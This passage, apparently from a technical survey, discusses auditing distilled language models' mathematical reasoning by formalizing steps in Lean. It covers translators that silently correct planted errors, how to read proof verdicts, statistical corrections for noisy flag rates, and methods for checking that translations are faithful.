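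Much of this variation is chance, because the main test used only one output for each text. When the researchers sampled eight outputs from ProofBridge on miniF2F, 18.4% of the time one of two translations of the same text was fully correct and the other was not. The figure was 20.1% for translations of two differently worded versions of the same proof. Across the three models tested this way, rewording added between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points to the rate of disagreement. The effect of wording is small in these models, but an auditor comparing a student before and after distillation would still have to allow for it.

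### Gemini's results in the two tests

The two studies gave Gemini different tasks. In FaithformBench, it received one step and the statements that step depended on, and it had to write only a Lean statement. In the other study, it received the whole problem and proof, and most of the text still implied the original value. If a problem asks for a proof that x = 7, a model can work out that 2x should be 14 even if the edited line gives a different number.

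The prompts also differed, since the first told Gemini to preserve mistakes and the second asked for a proof that compiles. No valid proof can derive 2x = 16 from 2x + 3 = 17. To keep the error, the model would have to leave a "sorry", submit a proof that fails, or avoid using the false line. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt that explicitly rewards preserving errors might give better results.

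The measurements also differ. FaithformBench checks whether the Lean statement is true or false, while the proof study checks whether the translation contains the edited value. The translation "12 = 12" fails the first test because it is true, but it would pass the second because it contains the edited value.

The wording of the theorem can't fully explain the reversals. Gui and colleagues also edited numbers and symbols in the problem statement and left the proof alone. In the clear cases, Gemini kept only 14% to 27% of these edits, while the other six systems kept between 45% and 90%. Gemini may have worked out the original problem from the unedited proof, or remembered it, since both collections are public.

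Based on this comparison, an auditor should give the translator each step with only its direct premises, clearly instruct it to preserve mistakes, and not require it to prove anything. But a line such as "so the width is 4" makes sense only with some context, and the more of the problem the translator is given, the more easily it can infer the correct version of the line. Neither study varied the context and the instructions separately, so it isn't clear which matters more.

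### Training that favors provable statements

Translators probably correct errors silently because developers train them to produce Lean that works. For example, if developers generate many translations and train the model only on those that a prover can prove, they would exclude every faithful translation of a false step but could include corrected ones. The training data would then contain many false steps that became true in translation and none that stayed false.

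Cornish and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for the specialized translators' behavior but did not test it. Testing it would require training two copies of the same model, one only on correct mathematics and the other on a mixture that includes faithfully translated mistakes.

The proof study offers some indirect support. Its ProofBridge model is the smallest Kimina prover, trained further on pairs of written and formal proofs. Among the clear cases, the original prover kept 10 of 164 edits to numbers and symbols in proofs (6%), and ProofBridge kept 254 of 613 (41%). Training a model to translate, instead of only to prove, seems to help it preserve errors. But ProofBridge still undid the edit in more than half of these cases, and it was not specifically trained to preserve errors.

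*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* describes the same conflict between goals. If a system succeeds whenever Lean accepts its proof, it can succeed without preserving the written argument. The article argues that this happened with OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, because the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

Training on provable output probably isn't the only reason translators correct errors. Gemini, a general-purpose model, restored the original in about 94% of the clear cases in the proof study. Language models learn which text is likely, and "2x = 14" is much more likely to follow "2x + 3 = 17" than "2x = 16" is. Translators also tend to solve the problem they are supposed to translate. *SAGE* reports that 70.9% of translations of open questions contained a guessed answer, which it calls "answer leakage". Its system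 reduced this rate to 2.7%, so better system design can at least limit the tendency.

### Planted mistakes and a student's own mistakes

Both studies used planted mistakes, not ones that a distilled model had made. The two kinds differ in ways that could make silent correction look more or less common than it would be in an audit.

A planted mistake usually conflicts with the text around it. In the edited proof, one line is 2x = 16, but the next is still x = 7. A student who made this mistake would probably go on to write x = 8, and the translator would have less reason to change the 16 back to 14. Edited proofs are more like traces that reach the right answer despite a bad step. They are relevant to distillation because filtering by the final answer lets such traces into the training data.

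On the other hand, some real mistakes are easier to hide than a planted wrong number. A translator can hide the mistake in "x² = 9, so x = 3" by adding the premise x > 0, which may look like harmless background, but no natural assumption makes 2 × 54 equal 118. FaithformBench consists mostly of calculations, so it may underestimate how often translators hide forgotten cases and missing conditions.

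The experiments also used tidier text than a distilled reasoning model is likely to write. Cornish and colleagues started with error-free solutions from older models, and Gui and colleagues used reference proofs. Long traces from distilled reasoning models contain false starts and vague references, which give a translator more to interpret.

The 2,221 ProcessBench solutions that Cornish and colleagues left out contain more natural mistakes, made by language models, and human experts have marked the first wrong step in each. Auditors could give those steps to the same eight translators and measure how many errors the translations preserve. This still wouldn't isolate the errors that distillation adds, because the solutions didn't come from a comparison of models before and after distillation.

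The measured rates may also be out of date. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that formalizing research-level mathematics went from possible to easy in about six months. He and his collaborators formalized a major theorem about the Navier-Stokes equations in roughly 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines of code. Translators have become much better at formalizing true theorems. But Goedel's results show that a translator can be good at this and still have a strong tendency to correct false theorems, so we can't infer from progress on research mathematics whether newer models preserve errors better.

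People learning to write proofs are another source of natural mistakes. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system for undergraduates who don't know Lean. A student types a proof or uploads a photograph of a handwritten one. The system translates it into Lean, checks it, and translates each Lean step back into ordinary language so the student can compare it with what they meant. Guo and colleagues treat silent repair as a failure because it would prevent students from seeing whether the system had correctly interpreted and checked their own reasoning.

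Twenty-three participants took part in a study of the system, which was also used in a course. Unlike planted errors, sessions like these could provide a real mistake and its author, who knows what the faulty sentence was supposed to mean. A distilled model's trace has no such author, so someone else would have to compare the back-translation with the trace.

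## What a proof or a failed proof says about the original step

Even when the translation is faithful, an audit's four verdicts (proved, refuted, unresolved and not translated) don't correspond exactly to "right" and "wrong".

### Proved steps

"Proved" means the kernel has accepted a proof that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises. If the translation is faithful, the original step is valid. If the translator silently corrected a mistake, as translators often did in the experiments with planted errors, the proof applies only to the corrected version.

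A faithfully translated step can also be verified for the wrong reason. In the user study of LeanSide, Guo and colleagues asked undergraduates to look at the Lean code behind the system's feedback. One saw that a verified step was true only because the equation reduced to 0 = 0, not for the reason they had in mind. Another learned that the prover had justified a step with the final conclusion of the proof, which made the argument circular. An auditor can prevent circular proofs by giving the prover only the earlier statements that a step depends on, but someone has to read a proof to see that it is trivial.

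### Refuted steps

"Refuted" means the kernel has accepted a proof of the negation, usually one that gives a counterexample. An auditor can also try the counterexample on the original sentence.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks a language model's reasoning about short programs. It translates each step into a logical implication and tests it with the SMT solver Z3. In one program, a counter j starts at 1 and goes up by 1 while j ≤ m. The model reasoned that j > m when the loop ends, so j = m + 1. Z3 found that this does not follow, because j > m also allows j = m + 2.

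j does equal m + 1 at the end, because it goes up by only 1 at a time, but the model used this without first establishing that j never exceeds m + 1. After the tool reported the faulty inference, the model added the missing bound, and the verification succeeded. A refutation therefore shows that a conclusion does not follow from the stated premises, but the conclusion may still be true.

The same refutation would have been a false alarm if the model had established the bound earlier and the translator had left it out. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 of them correct. The main causes of error included omitted context and confusion between programming and algebra, where the instruction to increase x by 1 became the equation x = x + 1. No number satisfies that equation, so a solver will refute it if it is the conclusion, but if it is a premise, the solver can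 prove any conclusion from it.

An auditor can often tell whether a gap came from the student or the translator by checking the counterexample against the whole trace. If the counterexample contradicts something the trace has already established, the translator probably dropped a premise. This check doesn't work for unresolved steps because they have no counterexample.

### Unresolved and untranslated steps

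"Unresolved" means only that a particular search ended without a proof or a refutation. The statement may be false, with a counterexample that the prover missed. It may be true but too hard to prove in the time allowed, or its proof may need a theorem that Mathlib lacks. As Cornish and colleagues note, Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that no prover can settle every statement. An auditor with a larger computing budget can also allow more attempts and leave fewer steps unresolved, even when the student's reasoning is the same.

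Researchers who work with provers generally don't treat a failed proof as a sign of bad mathematics. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that many failed Lean proofs start from a reasonable idea and then omit a necessary step, use a lemma that doesn't exist, or repeat themselves without making progress. *Magenta* (2026) has a language model sort failed proofs into mathematical errors and code errors. The model is instructed to label a failure a mathematical error only when the reasoning itself is false or insufficient and Lean's response exposes the defect. Timeouts, missing lemmas, unsolved proofs and ambiguous cases count as code errors.

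LeanSide gives some idea of how often a correct step goes unproved. It marks a step as unverified when its prover can't prove the translated statement, and it doesn't look for a refutation. Experts reviewed 1,038 correct steps from the user study. The system translated 1,020 of them faithfully but failed to verify 40 of those, or 4%. Some used an unusual approach that the system had no lemmas for. In others, the undergraduate had not declared what kind of object a symbol stood for. For example, the translator might treat the matrices in P = UΣV as ordinary numbers.

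Even at this low rate, the system reported an error in 11 of the 56 whole proofs (20%) that the experts considered fully correct.

The system also translated 95 of the wrong steps faithfully and accepted only one of them, which it never checked because it had misclassified the step as a restatement of a known fact. Among faithfully translated steps, it therefore failed to verify 94 wrong ones and 40 right ones, so about 70% of its flags were correct. That is a good result, but the researchers had built a library of lemmas around the expected solutions to the course's problems, and an auditor of arbitrary traces would not have such a library.

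When a step has no valid translation, the cause is usually a limit of the translator or the formal language, but sometimes it is the student's mistake. Some of the undergraduates forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean rejects such a product as ill-formed, so no valid statement can contain the mistake. In 12 cases, LeanSide's translator kept revising a statement until it compiled, and in doing so corrected a small mistake of this kind. The audit will either silently correct these errors or leave the step untranslated, but it will never refute the step. An auditor should read Lean's error message before setting an untranslated step aside.

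### How often failed Lean steps are sound

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Lean rejects mathematically sound steps. The goal was to train verifiers, which are models that read a proof in ordinary language and label each step as correct or incorrect. The training labels came from Lean because human labels are expensive.

The researchers gave a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, a theorem and asked for a proof in numbered steps. The model wrote each step both as a sentence of ordinary mathematics and as a line of Lean. The researchers did not ask it to make mistakes, and it could not repair any it made because it did not see Lean's response. Lean then checked the formal proof. The researchers labeled the steps before the first failure correct, and the failing step and all later ones incorrect.

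In a second call, a model examined each failure. If only the syntax was wrong, the model could try once to fix the line without changing the mathematics. Otherwise, it assigned the failure to one of ten classes. Six were for mathematical problems, such as a missing case or a false algebraic identity, and four were for formalization problems, such as applying a library theorem in a form that Lean does not accept.

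The researchers then tested these labels in a blind audit. Claude Opus 5 received 30 failed steps from each of six classes, along with the problem and the earlier steps, but not the class labels. It judged whether each step was true and adequately justified.

| Class of the first failure | Steps judged sound, out of 30 | Share of all failed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 | 2.7% |
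| Misapplied theorem | 26 | 9.2% |
| Other formalization failure | 26 | 9.5% |
| Misused automation | 23 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 | 21.3% |
| Invalid bound in an inequality | 13 | 11.3% |

The judge therefore considered 77% to 93% of the steps in the four formalization classes sound. In one example, the model had to prove that if d divides n, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. Its written step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but Lean rejected the accompanying line because it referred to this fact in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept.

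The last two rows are more troubling because they are the largest mathematical classes. The judge considered 13 of the 30 steps in each class sound, and the researchers believe most of these were correct steps that the second model had misclassified. They removed every proof whose first failure was in a formalization class, but these two mathematical classes make up about half of the remaining failures. If the judge is right, at least a fifth of the steps that LeanPRM still marks as a proof's first error are sound.

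Another audit covered whole proofs from the collection before this filtering. The judge found an error in only one of the 52 proofs that LeanPRM had labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 it had labeled incorrect. A successful check was therefore much better evidence that a proof was right than a failed check was that it was wrong, although a model had also confirmed that the prose of the successful proofs matched the Lean.

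These rates don't carry over directly to an audit of a student's trace. Lean tested only the one line of proof that the model wrote, whereas an audit's prover can try many proofs of the same statement. The judge was also a single language model and may have been too lenient. But the results show that a rejected proof is poor evidence of a mathematical error unless someone finds out why Lean rejected it.

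### A verifier trained on Lean's labels

Imperfect labels can still be useful for training. The filtered collection contains 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for matching the labels. The resulting verifier takes only ordinary language as input. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on PRM800K, which has about 800,000 human step labels. The table gives scores out of 100, but each test uses its own measure.

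| Test | Before training | Trained on human labels | Trained on Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, where people graded proofs of difficult problems, are more convincing. The researchers did not train a second verifier on the same proofs using labels from a language model instead of Lean, so they can't tell how much of the gain comes from Lean rather than from practice on proofs.

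On ProcessBench, Lean's labels hardly helped. The verifier trained on human labels scored 8.1 points higher, and its training data consisted of short solutions like those in the test. The researchers think most of the gap comes from different definitions of an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while LeanPRM marks the first step without adequate support. In a longer training run, the cases where the verifier flagged a step earlier than ProcessBench's human labelers rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. This fits the researchers' explanation, but nobody has checked those early flags.

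The definition of an error also affects how bad a student looks. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labeled 1,860 steps by strong language models and marked 780 (42%) wrong. Under their rules, a step that relies on an earlier mistake is also wrong. They would count two errors in the trace "2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16, so x = 8", but an audit that checks each inference separately would count one. Under the stricter rule, a student that makes one early slip in a long trace will have a very high error rate.

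### What verdicts mean when most steps are right

The value of a verdict also depends on how many steps are wrong to begin with. In an example with invented rates, an audit covers 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong, and the translator produces a valid statement for every step.

| | Refuted | Proved | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Right steps | 27 | 720 | 153 | 900 |
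| All steps | 77 | 750 | 173 | 1,000 |

If an auditor flags only the refuted steps, 50 of the 77 flags are correct. Precision, the share of flags that fall on wrong steps, is 65%, and recall, the share of wrong steps that are flagged, is 50%. Flagging both refuted and unresolved steps raises recall to 70% but lowers precision to 28%, because 180 of the 250 flags fall on correct steps. Of the proved steps, 4% are wrong.

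In this example, about 12% of unresolved steps are wrong, only slightly more than the 10% of all steps, because the prover leaves wrong steps unresolved about as often as right ones (20% compared with 17%). It refutes 50% of wrong steps but only 3% of right ones. By Bayes' theorem, a refutation therefore multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by about 17, from 1:9 to about 17:9.

A better prover would leave fewer steps unresolved. At best, it would prove the 153 unresolved steps that are right and refute the 20 that are wrong. Flagging refuted steps would then give 72% precision and 70% recall. A better prover could not fix the translation errors that made 30 wrong steps provable and 27 right steps refutable.

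The same audit's flags are also less reliable when the student makes fewer errors. If only 5% of steps were wrong and the other rates stayed the same, 47% of refuted steps would be wrong, rather than 65%. If 30% of steps were wrong, 88% of refuted steps would be wrong.

### Comparing a student before and after distillation

To find out whether distillation made a student's reasoning worse, an auditor would naturally compare how often the audit flags its steps before and after. Let e be the share of steps that are wrong, d the detection rate (the share of wrong steps that the audit flags) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of right steps that it flags). Then

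$$\text{flag rate} = e\,d + (1-e)\,f.$$

In the invented example, flagging everything unproved gives d = 0.7 and f = 0.2. Suppose distillation raises the share of wrong steps from 10% to 15%. The flag rate then rises from 0.07 + 0.18 = 25% to 0.105 + 0.17 = 27.5%. The 5-point increase in wrong steps produces only a 2.5-point increase in flags, because a wrong step is 50 percentage points more likely to be flagged than a right one.

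This calculation assumes d and f stay the same, but distillation also changes how the student writes. The new style might be harder to translate, or the student might take larger steps that are harder to prove. In the medical audit, for instance, the student wrote fewer steps per trace after distillation. The table shows what happens if f changes by 3 points while the real increase in errors stays at 5 points.

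| False-alarm rate after distillation | Flag rate after distillation | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 24.95% | None |
| 20% | 27.5% | 2.5 points |
| 23% | 30.05% | 5.05 points |

A small change in the false-alarm rate can therefore hide the increase in errors, make it look twice as large, or make one appear where there is none. If the student made no new errors and f rose from 20% to 23%, the flag rate would rise by 2.7 points, more than the real increase produces when the style stays the same. Nobody has measured how much distillation changes a formal audit's false-alarm rate, but the experiments with reworded and edited proofs suggest that a shift of a few points is possible.

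A change in the detection rate d matters less than a change in f, because most steps are right. If d fell from 0.7 to 0.6, perhaps because the translator repaired more mistakes in smoother prose, the measured rise would shrink from 2.5 points to 1 point. Only a 17-point fall in d would hide the increase completely, compared with a 3-point fall in f.

Counting only refuted steps would catch fewer errors but distort the estimated change much less. In the example, the rates become d = 0.5 and f = 0.03, and the same increase in errors raises the flag rate by about 2.4 points. If the new style also increased false alarms by the same proportion as in the last row of the table, from 3% to 3.45%, the flag rate would rise by 2.7 points.

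### Correcting the flag rate

If an auditor knows d and f, the formula can be solved for the true error rate:

$$e = \frac{\text{flag rate} - f}{d - f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form and notes that it assumes d is greater than f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two rates by having people label a sample that the automatic judge has also labeled.

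d and f need to be estimated separately for the original student and the distilled student. If f has risen to 23% for the distilled student and the auditor still uses the original student's 20%, the formula gives an error rate of 20% instead of 15%. The correction then makes the comparison between the students worse than using the uncorrected rates, because dividing by d − f magnifies the error in f.

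Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case where a correction with shared rates made a comparison between two models less accurate. He used language models to judge the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction put it 33 points behind. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen, where d − f was 0.38, than for Gemma, where it was 0.09.

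Using separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval, about −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts with the error rate that people find in a labeled sample from each model, then adjusts it for the difference between the judge's flag rates on that sample and on the full set. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the real difference.

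On mathematics questions, the models were almost equal, and the judge's reliability did not clearly differ between them. Gemma was still 4.6 points behind in the raw verdicts, a gap as large as the increase in flagged steps that Jiang and colleagues found on GSM8K. Fiedler studied language models as judges, but the same formulas apply to any audit that either flags a step or doesn't.

### Requirements for a fair comparison

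The auditor should use the same problems, pipeline and number of attempts per step for both versions of the student. It should also keep the Lean and Mathlib versions fixed, since LeanPRM's example shows that a sound step can fail because of how a library states a theorem. The auditor also needs a single rule for steps that rely on earlier mistakes.

The auditor could control for style by having a language model rewrite both students' steps in the same style before translation. The instructions Gui and colleagues wrote for their paraphrases would be a good model. They forbid changing any number, adding or removing a step, or supplying a missing justification, and require the rewriter to preserve the content even if it is wrong. A rewriter may still correct mistakes, just as a translator may. The auditor can test for this by planting known errors in both students' steps and counting how many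 remain after rewriting and translation. The same test estimates d for each student, though planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

The people who label a sample of each student's steps should not know which student wrote them. The sample must include steps that the audit passed, because otherwise it can't reveal missed errors. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and the difference between those rates, with confidence intervals. If the rates differ clearly, researchers should weaken their claims instead of choosing the correction that gives the best result.

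To measure a false-alarm rate of around 20% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs roughly 700 steps labeled correct from that student. Measuring the difference between two students' rates with the same precision takes about 1,400 from each, and more if mistakes cluster within traces. The experts in the medical audit labeled 450 steps in total.

An easier safeguard is to report all four verdicts separately. In the invented example, the real increase in errors raises the share of refuted steps from 7.7% to about 10%, while the share of unresolved steps stays at about 17%. If distillation had instead mainly increased the number of unresolved or untranslated steps, a change in style or step size would be a more likely explanation than new mistakes.

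## Ways to catch or avoid unfaithful translations

An audit also has to check its own translations. Two wrong steps from earlier are good tests of any such check, because the translator may silently correct them. In "2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16", it may replace 16 with 14. In "x² = 9, so x = 3", it may copy every symbol but add the premise x > 0.

### Comparing the translation with the original

Back-translation, the method HERMES uses, should catch the change from 16 to 14, as long as the model that translates the Lean statement into ordinary language isn't given the original step. The other case is harder to catch because the back-translation will begin "Let x be a positive real number", which a judge might accept as harmless background.

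The method assumes that the back-translation preserves every important detail of the formal statement. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where it doesn't. Isabelle has two power operators for different types of exponent, but both are translated back as "power". Similarly, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which returns zero when the result would be negative, could be translated back as an ordinary minus sign.

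The model judge can also skip the back-translation and compare the original directly with the Lean code. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested both methods on more than 2,100 mathematical statements paired with Lean versions, many of which they had altered by fixed rules. They set each method to wrongly flag about 3% of the faithful versions. Direct comparison caught 63.3% of the altered versions, compared with 58.9% for back-translation.

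A judge's verdict is more useful if it also identifies the fault. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, sorted translation errors into 28 types and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to output whether a translation matches, the type and location of any error, and a corrected version. The types include redundant conditions on a variable and conclusions that are too weak, both of which can cause silent corrections. An auditor could treat these two errors as more serious than a missing premise, which is more likely to cause a false alarm.

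To make the training data, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 plant errors in correct Lean statements. They kept 52,521 altered statements that compiled and whose error type a second check confirmed. On test data made the same way, the trained model located the error in 75% of cases and wrote an acceptable correction in 73%.

For the basic verdict, the model scored 0.88 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. This is only slightly better than a checker that rejected every translation, which would have scored about 0.86 because about three-quarters of the test translations were wrong.

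Recall is a better measure of how well the model detects natural mistakes. The model caught 84% of the planted errors, but only 65% and 49% of the errors in two collections of naturally occurring mistranslations. Some labels in the second collection are unreliable, but planted errors were probably still easier to catch.

### Comparing translations with one another

Another approach is to translate the same sentence several times and trust the version that comes up most often. This can help when a model makes different mistakes on different attempts. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 four times to formalize "the product of 0.666… and 6 is 4". Two attempts correctly used 2/3 for the recurring decimal, one used 0.66, and one used 0.6666.

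The system generates ten translations and uses automated provers to test which are equivalent. Two translations count as equivalent only if both their premises and their conclusions are equivalent. The system scores each translation by the size of its group of equivalents. On 400 problems from MATH, GPT-4's accuracy was 37.5% when the model ranked its own translations and 42.0% when they were ranked by this score. On miniF2F, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 41.1%. Adding a measure of how similar each back-translation was to the original text raised accuracy to 45.3% on MATH and 43.6% on miniF2F.

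Voting among several translations helps only if the translator usually translates faithfully. If it usually corrects errors, voting makes silent correction more common. Suppose each translation of a wrong step either keeps the error or corrects it, independently of the others. If the chance of keeping the error is 70%, a majority of nine translations will keep it about 90% of the time. If the chance is 30%, a majority will keep it only about 10% of the time.

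The equivalence test can also miss a loss of content. The system rewrites a numerical conclusion in terms of one new quantity to avoid matching variables with different names. That quantity is xy − 4 for the product above and 4 − 4 for the useless translation "4 = 4". Both equal 0, so the two count as equivalent. Li and colleagues rely on back-translation to tell them apart.

They also describe an easy test that any audit could use. The auditor replaces a translation's conclusion with 0 = 1 and tries to prove the result. If the proof succeeds, the premises contradict each other and the original verdict is worthless. This would catch the silent correction in which Kimina made x a natural number in "3ˣ = 5". The auditor would have to make an exception for proofs by contradiction, where the premises are supposed to conflict.

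*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) combines back-translation with an equivalence test. A model formalizes a sentence, translates the result back into ordinary language, and formalizes that new sentence without seeing the original. Z3 then tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, a model examines all four texts and identifies the first stage that changed the meaning. The system repairs that stage, redoes the later ones and tests again, up to three times.

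On 150 traffic rules from Texas law, repair raised the share of rules with equivalent versions from 45% to 85% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 61% to 83% for GPT-5.2. On 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, it rose from 62% to 86% for Claude and from 67% to 79% for GPT-5.2.

These figures measure agreement between two formal versions, not accuracy. A small language model also compared each rule with its back-translation and marked the rule as drifted if they seemed unrelated or contradictory. Across both models and both sets of rules, repair raised the number of equivalent pairs from 258 to 378 out of 453, but drifted rules fell only from 86 to 80. Drift is a noisy measure, but the gap between these two changes is large. One reason may be that more than half of the failures, according to Claude's diagnosis, came from the second formalization. Repairing that stage makes the two versions agree without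 changing the first, which is the version an auditor would use.

Passing the test is still some evidence that a translation is faithful. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed, and judged 13 of the 14 that passed to be faithful, compared with 8 of the 11 that failed.

For a wrong step, however, the test can pass an unfaithful translation or fail a faithful one. If the first formalization changes 16 to 14, the back-translation and the second formalization will also contain 14, so the silent correction passes. If the first keeps 16 but the second changes it to 14, the faithful translation fails. A diagnosing model might then attribute the failure to the first formalization and alter it, even though it was faithful. GPT-5.2 attributed the failure to the first formalization in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules,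 mostly because its instructions were to check the stages in order and stop at the first fault.

### Testing what follows from a statement

Two statements with the same meaning should have the same consequences. Mohammad and Sheikh use this idea in a method they call bidirectional provability fingerprinting. A language model writes probes from the original statement, such as special cases that should follow from it. A translator puts the probes into Lean. Automated tactics then have up to 30 seconds to determine whether the candidate translation implies a probe or the probe implies the translation. The system flags a translation if the pattern of results differs too much from what the original statement should produce.

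To get more informative probes, a program alters the original in a known way, for example by dropping a condition. The language model then looks for probes that separate the original from the altered version. With these probes, Mohammad and Sheikh caught 89.6% of the altered translations while wrongly flagging 3.0% of the faithful ones. The method was weakest on changes of type, where it caught 66%.

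Another test used 384 translations by a language model, with natural errors that two experts had labeled. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.77 against the experts' labels, the model judge scored 0.58, and the two experts scored 0.81 with each other.

The method could catch the added premise x > 0. The student's claim that x² = 9 implies x = 3 for every real x has a false special case: if (−3)² = 9, then −3 = 3. The version restricted to positive numbers doesn't imply this. But the language model would have to write this false statement as a probe, and the translator would have to put it into Lean without correcting it, which is the ability the method is supposed to test.

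It also depends on the prover being fairly weak. In ordinary logic, any two provable statements imply each other, because a prover can ignore the premise and prove the conclusion directly. One of the paper's examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set has a maximum. In a mistranslation, for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large, which is trivial because the same point will do. A prover that could prove the theorem from scratch would find the two equivalent. The time limit may prevent this for hard theorems, but most of a student's correct steps are easy to prove. For an audit, the main risk is that the method misses semantic drift, since a silent correction changes a false statement into a true one.

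Another example shows that matching probes can be misleading. A homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation such as addition. The original theorem says that a homomorphism between groups sends different elements to different places if it sends only the identity to the identity. The translation used monoids, which, unlike groups, don't need inverses. Every probe matched, but a separate check of the statement's types flagged the change, which Mohammad and Sheikh class as a difference in convention.

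But the version for monoids is false. One counterexample maps the whole numbers from 0 upward, under addition, to the set {0, 1}, where combining two numbers gives the larger. The map sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. It preserves the operation and sends only 0 to 0, but it sends both 1 and 2 to 1. The probes missed this case of error induction.

### When the original step is wrong

The table shows how each check should handle the two test steps. These answers are inferences from how the checks work, because the researchers didn't test the checks on wrong steps.

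| Check | 16 changed to 14 | Premise x > 0 added |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation with a judge | Likely to catch it | May accept the premise as background |
| Direct judge, such as FormalRx | Likely, unless it prefers true statements | Possible, as a redundant condition |
| Equivalence voting | Only if most translations keep 16 | Only if most translations omit the premise |
| Round-trip equivalence | No | No, if the back-translation keeps the premise |
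| Provability fingerprinting | Only if the probes keep the error | Only if a probe covers x = −3 |

The mathematical tests of these checks started with correct statements, and the legal rules weren't inferences, so they couldn't be valid or invalid. A faithful translation of a correct statement is true, so a checker can do well on the mathematical tests by rejecting formal statements that look false, without comparing them carefully with the original. If the original is wrong, this method leads the checker to reject a faithful translation and accept one that corrects the error.

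A judge may also share the translator's biases. Suppose a translator silently corrects 20 of 100 wrong steps. If the judge catches 63% of those corrections, it will miss about 7. But if it shares the translator's bias toward the corrected versions and approves 80% of them, it will miss 16. An auditor can't tell from the judge's average accuracy which number is closer to the truth.

The easiest response is to use a different model as the judge. Amrollahi and colleagues provide some evidence that this can help. When GPT-5.2 did the translation and repairs but Claude made the diagnoses, the share of equivalent rules rose from 83% to 91% for traffic and from 79% to 95% for wildlife. However, Claude may simply be better at diagnosis, and the researchers measured agreement, not silent corrections. Models from different companies may also share a tendency to predict 14 after "2x + 3 = 17, so 2x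 =".

It could help more to show each judge only one of the texts. One judge would decide whether the original step is valid, and another would decide whether the back-translation is valid. If the first says the step is wrong and the second says it is right, the translator may have corrected it. Neither judge has to notice the change from 16 to 14. The first judge does have to recognize the student's error, and if a model could do that reliably, there would be less need for a formal audit. But the judge only has to raise a suspicion, which a person can settle by comparing the two texts.

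### Planting errors to measure the audit

An auditor can measure silent correction by planting errors, as in FaithformBench, and running them through the whole pipeline. If the pipeline still marks 30 of 200 planted errors as proved, the estimated rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 21%.

The same steps can test the translation check on its own. For each planted error, the auditor would prepare a faithful translation, which is false, and a corrected one, which is true. A good check accepts the faithful translation and rejects the corrected one, so the test would expose a check that does the opposite because it merely selects true statements.

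Planted errors should include forgotten cases and missing conditions as well as wrong numbers. Tests on planted errors may still give overly optimistic results, as FormalRx's lower recall on natural errors suggests. The auditor therefore also needs a hand-labeled sample of the distilled model's own mistakes.

### Structured proofs in ordinary language

Another option is to keep the structure of a formal proof without using a formal language. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use a language model to rewrite a proof as modules. Each module states its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language, and a dependency graph links the modules.

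The method then has three further stages:

1. A model compares each module with the original proof and sends unfaithful ones back for rewriting. Its instructions tell it not to judge whether the original is correct.
2. A model checks each module separately, assuming that the results it relies on are true.
3. A final model goes back to the original proof and decides which of the reported errors are real and which the rewriting introduced.

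In one faulty solution to an Olympiad problem, for example, an early result is that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. Putting the earlier result next to the lemma made the error easy to find.

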